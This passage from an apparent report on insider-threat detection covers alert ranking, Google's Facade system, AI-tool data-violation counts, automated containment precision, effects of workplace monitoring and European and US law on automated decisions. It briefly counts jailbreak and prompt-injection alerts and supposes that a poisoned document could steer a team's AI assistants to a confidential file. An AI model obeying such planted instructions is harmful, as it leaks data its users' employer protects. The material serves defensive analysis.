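- **Rarity:** alerts of this type seldom occur.
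- **Irregular timing:** the alert doesn't follow a schedule, unlike false alerts from, say, a nightly backup.

The tests used eight sets of alerts from five environments. The sets ranged from 170 alerts to about 23,000, and the share of alerts caused by attacks ranged from 1% to 98%. Only one set included normal activity from a working company, recorded on 44 servers running business software, and even in that set the researchers simulated the attack. The other seven came from test networks with simulated users or background activity.

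Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The earlier comparison of counting methods used the same score. It is the probability that a random true alert ranks above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Uetz and colleagues' weighted mix of all five hypotheses reached a mean AUROC of 0.92. For each of the eight sets, they took the weights from the other seven, so the weights weren't tuned on the data used to test them. Ranking by severity alone, which they think many SOCs do, reached 0.72 and was at or near 0.5 on three sets. Variety and accumulation contributed most to the mix's performance, while rarity and irregular timing were no better than chance when used alone.

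This is good evidence that the method can help analysts decide what to read first. But the researchers didn't test it with analysts, who might distrust the ranking and read everything anyway. An attacker who knows the method could also spread out an attack so that its alerts never fall close together.

### Why a good ranking doesn't justify automatic action

In the hardest of the eight sets, only 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. The combined ranking scored 0.99 there and placed 43 of the 44 in the top tenth. An analyst with time to check only a tenth of the alerts would miss one real alert using this ranking, compared with an average of about 15 when ranking by severity.

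But the top tenth contains about 919 alerts, so roughly 876 of them were false. If software restricted a user or computer for each alert in that group, it would be wrong about 95% of the time. Many of the alerts would concern the same few machines, so there would be fewer separate restrictions, but they would be no more justified. An employee locked out by mistake may lose a morning of work, compared with the few minutes an analyst loses by opening a false alert.

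A detector can have a high AUROC even when most of its flags are wrong, because AUROC compares one true alert with one false alert at a time and doesn't account for how many more false alerts there are. Gelman and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.994 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, though only 9% of its flags were right. That score may also be inflated, because the calculation they describe uses the correct answers.

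A ranking is also only relative, so some alerts land in the top tenth every day, even when nobody attacks. Software needs an estimate of the chance that a particular alert is real, which the alert's rank doesn't provide. Uetz and colleagues checked how closely their scores matched the truth, but they gave true and false alerts equal weight. Their scores, like those of the prompt filters discussed earlier, can therefore overstate the chance of an attack where attacks are rare.

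The 0.92 result uses alerts from both before and after the one being ranked, so it requires a wait, typically of half an hour. That delay may be acceptable to an analyst working through a queue, but automatic containment is meant to act within minutes. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. In the longest set, where the attack lasted eight days, it fell from 1.00 to 0.60. There are few earlier alerts to count at the start of an attack, when a restriction could prevent the most harm.

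## What detectors achieve inside working organisations

Google is one of the few employers to have described in detail how it looks for malicious insiders among real staff. It has used a system called Facade since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works and reports a test in which volunteers attacked the company from inside. The researchers were testing their own system, but they mixed the attacks into the real activity of more than 100,000 employees, which made the test more realistic than any on the synthetic CERT staff.

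### How Facade judges an access

When an accountant at Google opens a spreadsheet, Facade compares a description of the accountant with a description of the spreadsheet. The accountant's description contains their type of job, time at the company and closest colleagues. Facade identifies those colleagues from shared meetings, managers, cost centres and code reviews. A one-to-one meeting counts for more than a meeting of fifty people, and private meetings don't count. The spreadsheet's description contains only who has opened it before and how often. Facade doesn't use what the file contains or whether the accountant read it or shared it.

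Neural networks turn each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists is the anomaly score. The score is low if the spreadsheet's usual readers are the accountant's colleagues, and high if they are chip designers the accountant has never met.

This design avoids a common problem with software that compares people only with their own past, which can flag someone just for changing jobs. An accountant who moves to a new team will open unfamiliar files, but the new colleagues open the same files, and Facade updates its descriptions of staff every day. The model doesn't use employees' identities, so it can also score people who joined after it was trained.

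### Training on harmless activity

Google has few known malicious insiders to learn from, and the next one may behave differently. Its engineers therefore train Facade on ordinary activity, all of which they assume to be harmless, and create suspicious examples by pairing employees with documents that other employees opened. If Alice opened a sales forecast and Bob opened a chip design, Facade learns to distinguish those two real pairs from two invented ones, Alice with the chip design and Bob with the forecast.

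Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained this way ranks events by a quantity called lift. If *a* is the access and *c* is the description of the person:

lift = P(*a*, *c*) / (P(*a*) × P(*c*))

Lift compares how often a group of staff accesses a resource with how often it would if the two were unrelated. Suppose one access in 1,000 across the company is to the payroll table. If payroll staff make one in ten of their accesses there, their lift is 100. If engineers make one in a million there, their lift is 0.001, and Facade would rank an engineer's access as far more suspicious. An access isn't suspicious just because hardly anyone opens the file.

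The assumption that all past activity was harmless must sometimes be false. To measure the effect, the engineers planted the volunteers' attacks in the training data and labelled them as normal. Facade could still detect some attack events at a strict setting when the data contained up to four copies of each. With 256 copies, it did worse than chance. So one undiscovered thief in last year's logs probably won't stop Facade from detecting attacks, but it could learn to treat a harmful habit as normal if many employees share it.

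### From unusual events to unusual people

Even a low error rate produces many alerts at Google's scale, so Facade filters out some high-scoring events before anyone sees them. It removes events in which several people with similar colleagues open similar files at about the same time, on the assumption that they share a business reason, such as an audit. This is safe as long as an attacker can't easily control several accounts at once. For requests to internal websites and services, the filter cut the false positive rate by a factor of more than 20 at the strictest settings. It nearly halved the rate for database tables and made no noticeable difference for documents.

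Facade then scores each person's activity over the past seven days. It groups similar actions, takes the highest score from each group and adds those scores together. Loading one web page can trigger many background requests, and a plain total would make anyone who opened that page look dangerous. Grouping counts those requests roughly once, while a person who looks at chip designs, creators' earnings and unpublished AI research still accumulates three high scores. Simpler ways of combining the scores needed far more reviews to find as many attackers. This fits the earlier finding that counting the different detection rules triggered works better than counting all alerts.

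### Fifteen volunteer attackers

Fifteen full-time Google employees, most of them software engineers, spent two weeks trying to find sensitive information outside their normal work. Their targets were a future hardware product, AI research, security research and the inner workings of a media-sharing platform. They chose their own methods, used the access they already had and took nothing out of the company. Investigators later matched the employees' reports to 980 logged events. The model's training data ended 90 days before the exercise.

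The table shows what analysts would have found at different levels of effort. The daily numbers for single events are based on the about 10 billion events a year that Google has left after engineers remove duplicates.

| What analysts review | Reviews a day | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| The top 3 events in a million | About 80 | The highest-ranked attack event |
| The top 1 event in 100,000 | About 270 | 4 of the 980 attack events, all aimed at the hardware product |
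| The top 1 event in 10,000 | About 2,700 | Almost 10% of the hardware events, and at least one event for three of the four targets |
| The ten highest-ranked people | 10 | 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers |

Facade's false positive rate for single events, as low as 0.0003%, comes from the first row. That rate still produces about 80 reviews a day, and it applies only to the easiest event to find. Kantchelian and colleagues consider continuous review of single events too expensive to use in production.

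Ranking people is much more practical. Facade's false positive rate for attackers is below 0.01% of users a day, and for 100,000 users that limit works out as

100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 false alarms a day

A small team can handle that number. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, which Kantchelian and colleagues say is common in published research, the same workforce would produce 1,000 false alarms a day.

But with ten reviews a day, analysts would miss 11 or 12 of the 15 attackers. The engineers accept these misses to keep the workload manageable, and Google has other defences. Investigating one attacker may also lead to others working with them.

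Most alerts would be wrong despite the "0.01%" figure. If all fifteen volunteers attacked in the same fortnight, analysts reviewing ten people every day would carry out 140 reviews and find three or four attackers, a precision of 2% to 3%, assuming that no real insiders were among the others. With one attacker in the company instead of fifteen, and the same chance of detection, precision would be about 0.2%.

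This is acceptable at Google, which sends Facade's alerts to analysts. They can review ten people a day and clear nearly all of them without those people ever knowing. It would be a very poor basis for locking accounts. By the break-even rule, a correct restriction would have to prevent more than 500 times as much harm as a wrong one caused, counting only the harm the insider would do before an analyst got to the case.

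### How far the result carries

The exercise probably favoured Facade. Its organisers asked the volunteers to look outside their normal work, which is the behaviour the system detects, and the calculation assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they review. But the volunteers devised their own attacks, and some of their actions, such as looking people up in the company directory, were almost impossible to distinguish from normal work. At the strict settings, a model whose training data ended a year before the attacks performed about as well as a newer one.

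Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade found several previously unknown malicious events in its first weeks, including early reconnaissance. In a conference talk, *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025) add that it had scanned billions of events a day for seven years. This long service is weaker evidence than it could be, because neither account gives the share of alerts in real use that were correct. That figure would be more useful to another employer than anything in the volunteer test.

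Facade's main weakness is that it can't detect a rogue employee who misuses files relevant to their own job. For example, an accountant who steals the ledger they work on every day appears to be doing their normal work. Attackers can also make their activity look a little more normal by arranging meetings with people in the target team, although those people may question the reason for the meetings.

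This weakness matters a great deal for AI misuse because the published system covers documents, database tables and requests to internal services, but not prompts. It wouldn't register a jailbreak attempt. If the accountant pasted the ledger into a public chatbot, the only event Facade could score would be the opening of the ledger, which is normal.

AI agents are another gap because they have no managers or meetings from which to build a description, and Kantchelian and colleagues leave open how to describe them. Assistants that work under their users' names might also cause problems. If an accountant asks a broad question and the assistant searches forty files in other departments, the log could show forty unusual accesses by the accountant. A poisoned document might send a whole team's assistants to the same confidential file, and the filter for common events could then discard those accesses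 as shared business. Both problems are guesses, but an employer could test for them before applying such a system to an assistant's logs.

### What staff send to AI tools

Netskope, which sells software that inspects and blocks transfers to AI tools, publishes counts of the events that Facade would miss. Netskope (2026) reports that the average organisation had 69 "upstream" data policy violations a week, up from 44 a year earlier. In an upstream violation, a person or agent tries to send data to an AI tool against the organisation's policy. The busiest quarter of organisations had roughly 300 to 400 a week. "Downstream" violations, in which an AI tool returns data that the user isn't allowed to have, rose from 12 a week to 31. The figures come from a subset of Netskope's customers between June 2025 and July 2026.

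Lagonsin (2026), in *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*, gives the number of alerts of each kind. The last column of the table shows who or what Netskope thinks usually causes them.

| Kind of alert | Per 10,000 AI alerts | Usual cause, according to Netskope |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream data violation | 8,752 | Staff trying to work faster, unaware of the policy |
| Downstream data violation | 924 | Staff trying to work faster with a tool that can reach too much |
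| Inappropriate content | 154 | Staff behaviour, mostly a matter for human resources |
| Prompt injection or jailbreak | 129 | An insider or outsider acting deliberately |
| Request for sensitive data | 28 | Someone deliberately seeking restricted data |
| Malicious code in a response | 5 | An attacker, or sometimes a fault in the model |

About 97% of the alerts fall into the two categories that Netskope attributes mainly to staff trying to be productive, and fewer than 2% fall into those it considers adversarial. However, Netskope assigns these motives to whole categories rather than to individual alerts. An employee who sends the customer list to a personal chatbot before joining a competitor would therefore appear in the top row with the careless majority, and a payroll clerk who asks an innocent question about salaries could appear among the deliberate requests.

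The breakdown also shows roughly how rare jailbreak and injection alerts are. A typical organisation sends 4,731 prompts a week and has 69 upstream violations. If it has the same mix of alerts, it would also get about one jailbreak or injection alert a week, or about one per 4,700 prompts, and some of these alerts would presumably be false. The estimate is crude because large customers dominate the pooled alerts, but it fits the low attack rate that Shire and Kim called realistic.

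### Why a violation isn't a harmful act

A violation in these counts means somebody's activity matched a rule. The rule may misclassify the data, as when a spreadsheet of made-up test customers looks like a real one. Netskope's definition also includes attempts, so a paste that the software blocked can count even though no data left the company. An agent that retries the same upload five times could add five violations without any new decision by a person.

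The count of violations depends on policy as much as on behaviour. If an employer approves a chatbot for source code, pasting code into it stops being a violation. In a January 2026 report covering the previous year, Netskope found that half of organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for generative AI. Their staff may be sending out sensitive data without adding to the count. Netskope concludes that the true exposure is greater than its figures show, which is plausible. For the same reason, a company's count will jump when it first buys software to detect violations, even if its staff become more careful.

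Weekly prompts at the average organisation more than tripled over the year to July 2026, while upstream violations rose by 57%. Violations per prompt therefore roughly halved, from about 2.9% to 1.5%. A rise in the total number of violations is thus poor evidence that people's behaviour has got worse. The lower rate doesn't prove that it has improved, since part of the fall may be because coding agents now send many of the prompts.

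Locking users out after every violation would be unworkable. The January report found that 3% of AI users at the average organisation committed a total of 223 violations in a month. In the quarter of organisations with the most violations, 13% of users committed 2,100. An employer in that group that disabled accounts after one violation would lock out about one in eight AI users every month.

For downstream violations, restricting the user may miss the cause. In *Beyond Shadow AI*, Canzanese (2026) says the problem is "no longer a user behavior problem" but lies in how companies connect AI tools to internal data. Canzanese runs threat research at Netskope, which has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but it makes sense. If an assistant shows the accountant a document the accountant should never have been able to reach, the company needs to fix the assistant's access.

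### How precise attack disruption is

Microsoft reports a precision of at least 99% for automatic attack disruption, far higher than that of these alerts. The figure is for automatic containment itself, not for alerts that analysts review.

Microsoft classifies each detection as right or wrong using machine-learning outputs, links between signals from its different products, and experts' judgements. The first two resemble the methods that led to the restriction, so they may repeat the same errors. For example, if the detector mistakes an administrator's unusual but legitimate script for an attack, the software that grades the detector could too. Expert review is a better check, but Microsoft doesn't give a sample size or say what share of detections the experts examine.

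In *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Microsoft researchers Freitas and Gharib (2024) describe TITAN, a system they built to rate how likely internet addresses, files and email senders are to be malicious, based on their links to known threats. After Microsoft added these ratings, the share of incidents that its software disrupted rose by 21%, and the software acted 1.9 times as fast. Freitas and Gharib report 99% precision, based on customer feedback and experts' review of thousands of incidents. They don't give separate results for ransomware and email fraud, or for disabled accounts and isolated devices. Customer feedback can also miss errors, since an analyst who quickly reverses a mistaken lockout may not tell Microsoft.

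Once the software has disrupted an alert, TITAN gives that alert the highest possible score for malice and treats the addresses, files and senders connected with it as more suspicious. A wrong disruption could therefore make another more likely until somebody corrects the first.

SecureIQLab (2024), an outside laboratory, also tested Microsoft's Defender. It gave the product as a whole the maximum score for resistance to false positives, because Defender let harmless traffic and applications through without interrupting users. But a perfect test score is limited evidence, because a detector that makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless events could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.3%. At 200,000 events a day, that rate would produce about 600 false alarms.

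Still, Microsoft's 99% precision figure doesn't have to be exact to justify automatic action against the attacks it covers. At that precision, automatic action prevents more harm than it causes as long as a wrong restriction does less than 99 times the harm that a correct one prevents. If the true precision were 90%, the limit would be nine times, and a company facing ransomware would usually still benefit. But the figure doesn't show how many attacks the software did not act on, and Microsoft doesn't report a separate figure for AI misuse.

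Precision is lower in a newer Microsoft system that searches for attacks other detectors have missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes the system, an AI agent that investigates existing incidents, looks for evidence for and against an attack, and raises new alerts for analysts. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct and about 217 wrong. Tens of thousands of organisations have the agent, so at most about 2% of them graded any alerts, and they may not be typical.

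By the break-even rule, 80% would be enough for many automatic restrictions. But the agent starts from incidents that Microsoft's software has flagged as important, where real attacks are much more common than among staff in general, so it would do worse if a company used it on everyone's prompts. The grades also apply to whole alerts, not to each account or device listed in an alert. The median investigation of a single incident takes 28 minutes, and a fast attacker may have finished by then.

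## Effects on analysts and employees

Analysts who see mostly false alarms may start closing alerts without reading them properly. Employees who expect a lockout may hide a mistake they would otherwise have reported. Either habit would leave a company less safe than the detector's test results suggest, because an error rate doesn't measure how people respond to the detector's mistakes.

### What "99% false positives" means

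*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), the best-known study of analysts and false alarms, came out shortly before ChatGPT. The researchers surveyed 20 security practitioners online, then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK, for about an hour each. They stopped recruiting when interviews no longer produced new themes. Senior managers passed on the invitations, so the sample wasn't random.

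The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false positives among the SOC's alarms, not a measurement. The analyst added that "we still have to look at them". In the online survey, one person said that one alert in 100 turned out to be a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from "benign triggers", where the activity matched the rule but had a legitimate explanation. For example, one SOC received a flood of alarms about outdated versions of Java that its customers hadn't replaced. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers, so the figure doesn't mean that the software was broken. The prevalence of benign triggers may help explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff didn't regard false positives as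 a serious problem.

When a security engineer pastes a sample jailbreak into the company's assistant, the resulting alert is a benign trigger, because the filter has identified the text correctly but the engineer isn't misusing the assistant. A note of the engineer's job would help here, but a more accurate filter wouldn't. If software locks the engineer out, the restriction is just as wrong as one that follows a false alarm. An employer deciding whether to automate containment therefore has to count benign triggers, even though a vendor can reasonably leave them out of its false positive rate.

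Analysts often lack the context that would explain an alarm. One interviewee's team investigated strange network traffic before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. The networking team, which sat next to them, didn't know about it either. Outsourced SOCs depend on what their customers choose to share, and interviewees said analysts there pass on doubtful alarms for fear of looking incompetent. An outside analyst who sees that an accountant opened forty payroll files may not know that the company is being audited that week.

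Checking alarms is tedious, and Alahmadi and colleagues warn that it can lead to burnout and eventually to desensitisation, or alert fatigue, in which analysts stop responding to alarms as they should. They also report that most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, because false alarms have left them with little trust in their tools. Alert fatigue therefore creates pressure to automate, but the false alarms that are its main cause also give analysts a good reason not to.

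### Workloads in 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys suggest that the problem has grown. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. A fifth said they encountered false positives "very frequently", defined as more than 80%, up from 13%.

In the same survey, 66% of organisations had automated part of their response, but only 13% had fully automated it, down from 16%. Lemon suggests that caution about false positives and business impact explains the fall. That fits what Alahmadi and colleagues heard, but a three-point drop in a survey of roughly 300 people could easily be chance.

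Estimates of the workload vary widely. SANS Institute's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each alert. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), from a company that sells AI tools for this work, reports medians of about 100 alerts a day and about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation. Investigating 100 alerts at that rate would take more than nine analysts a full day, and 35% of the SOCs in that survey have fewer than ten analysts.

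The SANS paper also reports that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep up with their alerts and that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. In an overloaded SOC, "human review" may mean that an analyst looks at an alert for a few seconds and clicks a button.

Even careful reviewers may struggle to explain their decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a working SOC judged whether real alarms from that SOC indicated true security problems. They were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample was small and came from one SOC, but the result is awkward for an employer that relies on an analyst's judgement to restrict a colleague, because the colleague will want to know the reason.

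Losing experienced analysts makes these problems worse, because much of their skill lies in knowing what is normal at one company. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed 444 security staff and found that 32% thought management gave close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 59% in a separate survey of security leaders. Asked for the most effective way to keep staff, 26% named meaningful work and 14% named money. Clearing hundreds of blocked prompts from curious colleagues is unlikely to feel meaningful, so an employer that sends every refusal to the SOC may see more analysts resign.

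### How monitoring changes behaviour

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, found that people follow rules less closely when someone is watching, contrary to what employers usually expect. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Those under monitoring were substantially more likely to ignore instructions, take unapproved breaks and steal office equipment, among other things. The survey result could simply mean that employers with more misconduct do more monitoring.

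The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They gave everyone a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. The people who believed they were under surveillance cheated more. They were also more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, and Thiel and colleagues attribute the extra cheating to this belief.

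Fair treatment weakened the effect. *Stripped of agency* (2023), a study published in a management journal, varied how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less.

However, cheating on a task in an experiment is very different from stealing a customer database, and Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has deterred specific acts such as theft by restaurant workers. A field experiment at a telemarketing company also suggests that monitoring deters misconduct. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the company normally deducted unconfirmed pledges from callers' bonuses. When it told callers about fewer of their bad calls, making its checks look weaker than they were, cheating rose, although a substantial number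 of callers stayed honest.

The two experiments are compatible if the kind of monitoring matters. The telemarketing check looked for one form of cheating and directly penalised anyone caught, whereas the other experiment used general surveillance. Software that blocks the upload of a customer list resembles the telemarketing check, while a risk score based on everything an employee types is closer to general surveillance. Neither experiment involved AI tools, but together they suggest that narrow controls are preferable to broad scoring.

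Studies of monitoring in general mostly link it to more stress and worse attitudes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. Scientific American reports that, in Ravid's analysis, every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. It also describes a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, in which those who felt watched reported more pressure and less autonomy and privacy.

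Employees may resent monitoring more when software does it. In Cornell University research reported in SHRM's *AI Surveillance in the Workplace Linked to Employee Resistance*, participants under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy, complained more, performed worse and were more inclined to quit.

Some findings are positive. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) found that monitoring was associated with better job performance among 223 employees in China, whether its purpose was to develop staff or to prevent misconduct. *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance*, a case study of a local authority, found that surveillance can reinforce trust. The way an employer monitors staff seems to matter at least as much as the decision to monitor them.

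Some employees respond to monitoring by misleading the software. In a survey reported in ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control*, one in six said they used a mouse jiggler, a gadget or program that makes an idle computer look busy. They do this mainly because of productivity tracking, but insider-threat analytics use the same sort of activity to establish what is normal, so unusual activity becomes a less reliable warning sign as more staff fake theirs.

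These studies measured cheating, stress and performance, so it is harder to say whether containment stops people from owning up to mistakes. The NCSC's warning that blame silences colleagues is plausible, and a company has a lot to lose if it is right. In Crowley's survey, 77% of respondents said that user reports trigger a response from their SOC, almost as many as the 78% who named automated SIEM alerts. An accountant who rings to say "I've just pasted the wrong file into ChatGPT" gives the SOC better information than most alerts do. But the accountant may say nothing if the last person who rang lost access to their account for two days.

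### Approved tools, blocked tools and personal accounts

A common argument against blocking AI tools is that staff will move to personal accounts, where the company can't see what they do. The opinion piece *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (Goyal, 2026) argues that bans increase the risk. *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability* (Hale, 2026) reports that two-thirds of workers use unapproved AI tools, but that doesn't show that blocking is the reason. Some may have no approved tool, and others may prefer the one they use at home.

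A better test would compare similar teams before and after a block, and would have to include use on private phones, which the employer can't log. Without such a test, it remains a reasonable guess that employees move their AI use elsewhere. This is more likely when the company blocks a useful tool and offers nothing in its place. If an employer's logs show that use of a blocked chatbot has fallen by 500 prompts a day and use of the approved one hasn't risen, people have either stopped using AI for that work or are doing it elsewhere.

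Moving everyone to approved tools wouldn't end the leaks. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports on a November 2026 survey of 400 IT security decision-makers at companies with more than 500 employees, half in the UK and half in the US. Of the 400, 47% said they had had sensitive data exposed through AI tools. Of those, 77% said an approved tool was involved, which is about 36% of the whole sample.

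BlackFog, which commissioned the survey, sells software that stops data from leaving companies, and its chief executive concludes from the results that companies need technical controls to prevent such leaks. The 77% also doesn't show that approved tools are more dangerous, because staff may use them far more. The company can also see what happens in approved tools, whereas it may never discover a leak through a personal account. Only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so many of those who reported no exposure may not know whether any occurred.

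In the survey, 98% of companies had an AI usage policy, but 35% had a written policy on what staff must not put into prompts and no technical means of enforcing it. While 54% could block or restrict unapproved tools, 32% could detect their use but not consistently stop it. And 56% said that AI agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. A company that only has a written rule could begin with a warning that appears when someone pastes a customer list, before considering automated containment.

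### Guidance and the determined thief

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have made the most developed case for support over sanctions. Their approach, which they call positive deterrence, uses management practices that give employees their own reasons to protect the organisation. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* focuses on "perceived organizational support", employees' belief that their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. The paper argues that most people who harm an employer started out loyal and turned against it under stress, often after the organisation handled the situation badly. Monitoring and punishment can then add to the resentment that motivates sabotage and theft.

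The main data come from a study by the university's Software Engineering Institute (2016). Its researchers examined three cases of deliberate harm by disgruntled insiders, all of whom had seen their employer as unsupportive. They then surveyed members of an information-sharing group for insider-threat specialists and received usable answers from 23 organisations, one person from each. Respondents who thought staff felt better supported also reported less misbehaviour, about one point lower on the survey's scales for each extra point of support (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71).

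This evidence is weak. Each respondent estimated both the support and the misbehaviour, so someone with a gloomy view of their employer would have scored it badly on both. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the Software Engineering Institute acknowledges that its sampling method rules out general conclusions. Misbehaviour might also make an employer less supportive. The later article calls the wider literature convincing and cites a good deal of organisational psychology, but much of that concerns ordinary misconduct rather than data theft.

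One objection is that guidance doesn't stop a determined thief. A training video or flexible hours won't deter an accountant who has accepted a job with a competitor and wants to take the client list. The telemarketing experiment supports this objection, since it found that some people cheat when they think nobody is checking.

Carnegie Mellon's researchers largely accept the point. They describe controls as necessary and recommend pairing them with support, such as combining sanctions for rule-breaking with confidential grievance procedures. They also want investigators to look for evidence that would clear a suspect as well as evidence of guilt. An accountant's manager could provide such evidence in one phone call by confirming that there is an audit.

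The dispute is mostly about how to treat the majority who aren't thieves. A simulation in the 2016 study assumed that 18% of staff are disgruntled and that 0.2% of those begin an attack each year. For a company of 1,000 people, that is about one attack every three years. The researchers picked these numbers partly to make the model work, so they aren't an estimate of how common attacks really are. But even if attacks were ten times as common, sanctions would fall mainly on people who were careless, curious or wrongly flagged.

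### European limits on monitoring and automated decisions

EU law restricts both the monitoring and the lockout. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to prompts, alerts and risk levels that relate to an identifiable employee. The employer needs a legal basis for processing this data, and consent is usually a poor one because employees can't freely refuse. Most employers rely on their legitimate interests instead. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. If monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the employer must also carry out a written impact assessment before the monitoring starts.

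Human-rights law also requires employers to notify staff of monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. It did so partly because the Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring was and that it might include reading his messages. An employer that turns on full prompt logging should therefore tell staff that it can read what they type, rather than rely on a general line about "monitoring for security purposes".

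Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

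Blocking one upload for ten minutes almost certainly falls below that threshold, and dismissal is well above it. A lockout lies somewhere between, and its length and consequences probably matter most. An hour without email is a nuisance, but a week without access could cost a salesperson their commission. Short automatic restrictions that continue only if a person approves them are therefore the safer design on both legal and cost grounds.

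Adding a human reviewer doesn't help if the reviewer only confirms what the software has decided. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An insider risk level might also count as an automated decision if managers routinely act on it. Also in 2023, a Dutch appeal court found too little real human involvement in Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. A security operations center that clears an alert every few seconds could face the same objection.

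The UK relaxed its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more decisions without human involvement. People still have the right to get an explanation, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

### Works councils and US state rules

In some European countries, an employer can't introduce such a system on its own. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff, a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers software that rates users by risk. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

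In 2024, the labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, as its works council had asked. This was partly because the employer had no access to the accounts and so couldn't use them to monitor anyone. A German employer that leaves staff on private accounts can therefore avoid negotiating with the works council, but it has no logs when something goes wrong. If the two sides do negotiate, they can agree in advance who may read prompts, how long the company keeps them and whether it may use them in disciplinary cases.

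US federal law gives employees no general right to contest an automated restriction at work, and state rules mostly concern notice. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York's law requires written notice on hiring, which the employee must acknowledge. None of the three laws stops software from disabling an account once the employer has given notice.

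California goes further, with a privacy law that covers the employees of larger businesses. From January 2027, regulations under that law apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including suspension and dismissal. Employers must give notice beforehand and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A brief lockout probably doesn't count as a suspension, but software sending someone home without pay more likely would. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as discipline or discharge, and has banned uses that have a discriminatory effect.

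### Hiding names and contesting flags

Replacing names with pseudonyms, as Purview does by default, lets an analyst judge the activity before knowing whose it is. This protects an employee from a reviewer who dislikes them, and from gossip if the flagged activity proves harmless. The protection is partial because a prompt such as "draft an email about my maternity leave to the Leeds office" may identify its author. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised records are still personal data for an employer that can restore the names.

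Automatic containment weakens this protection. When software disables the accountant's account, the help desk finds out, and so does anyone whose email goes unanswered. Holding a single upload draws much less attention.

An employer also needs a rule for when to reveal employees' names to analysts. If the evidence suggests a stolen account, the analyst should get the name immediately in order to call the owner. If it suggests a dishonest employee, a second person, perhaps from human resources or the legal department, could first check that the evidence justifies revealing the name. An analyst who can't tell which it is should treat the account as stolen, because delay would help an intruder.

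Employees who have the right to contest a flag need a way to do so even if they have lost access to email. The message on the screen should give them a phone number or tell them that a colleague can raise the case for them. It should also state what the software restricted and roughly why, although in a suspected theft the company may reasonably withhold the details until it has secured the evidence.

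When an employee challenges a restriction, the reviewer should be someone other than the person who approved it, and will need more than a risk score. Analysts often can't justify even correct decisions afterwards, so they should record their reasons when they decide. If the challenge succeeds, the company should correct the employee's risk level as well as restore access, or the same mistake will count against the employee next time.

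Successful challenges also give the SOC a confirmed list of its own mistakes, which it rarely has. The list will be incomplete, because many people will wait out a short restriction instead of arguing about it. A company that received no challenges should check that employees know how to make one before concluding that its software is always right.

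## How AI providers monitor abuse and restrict accounts

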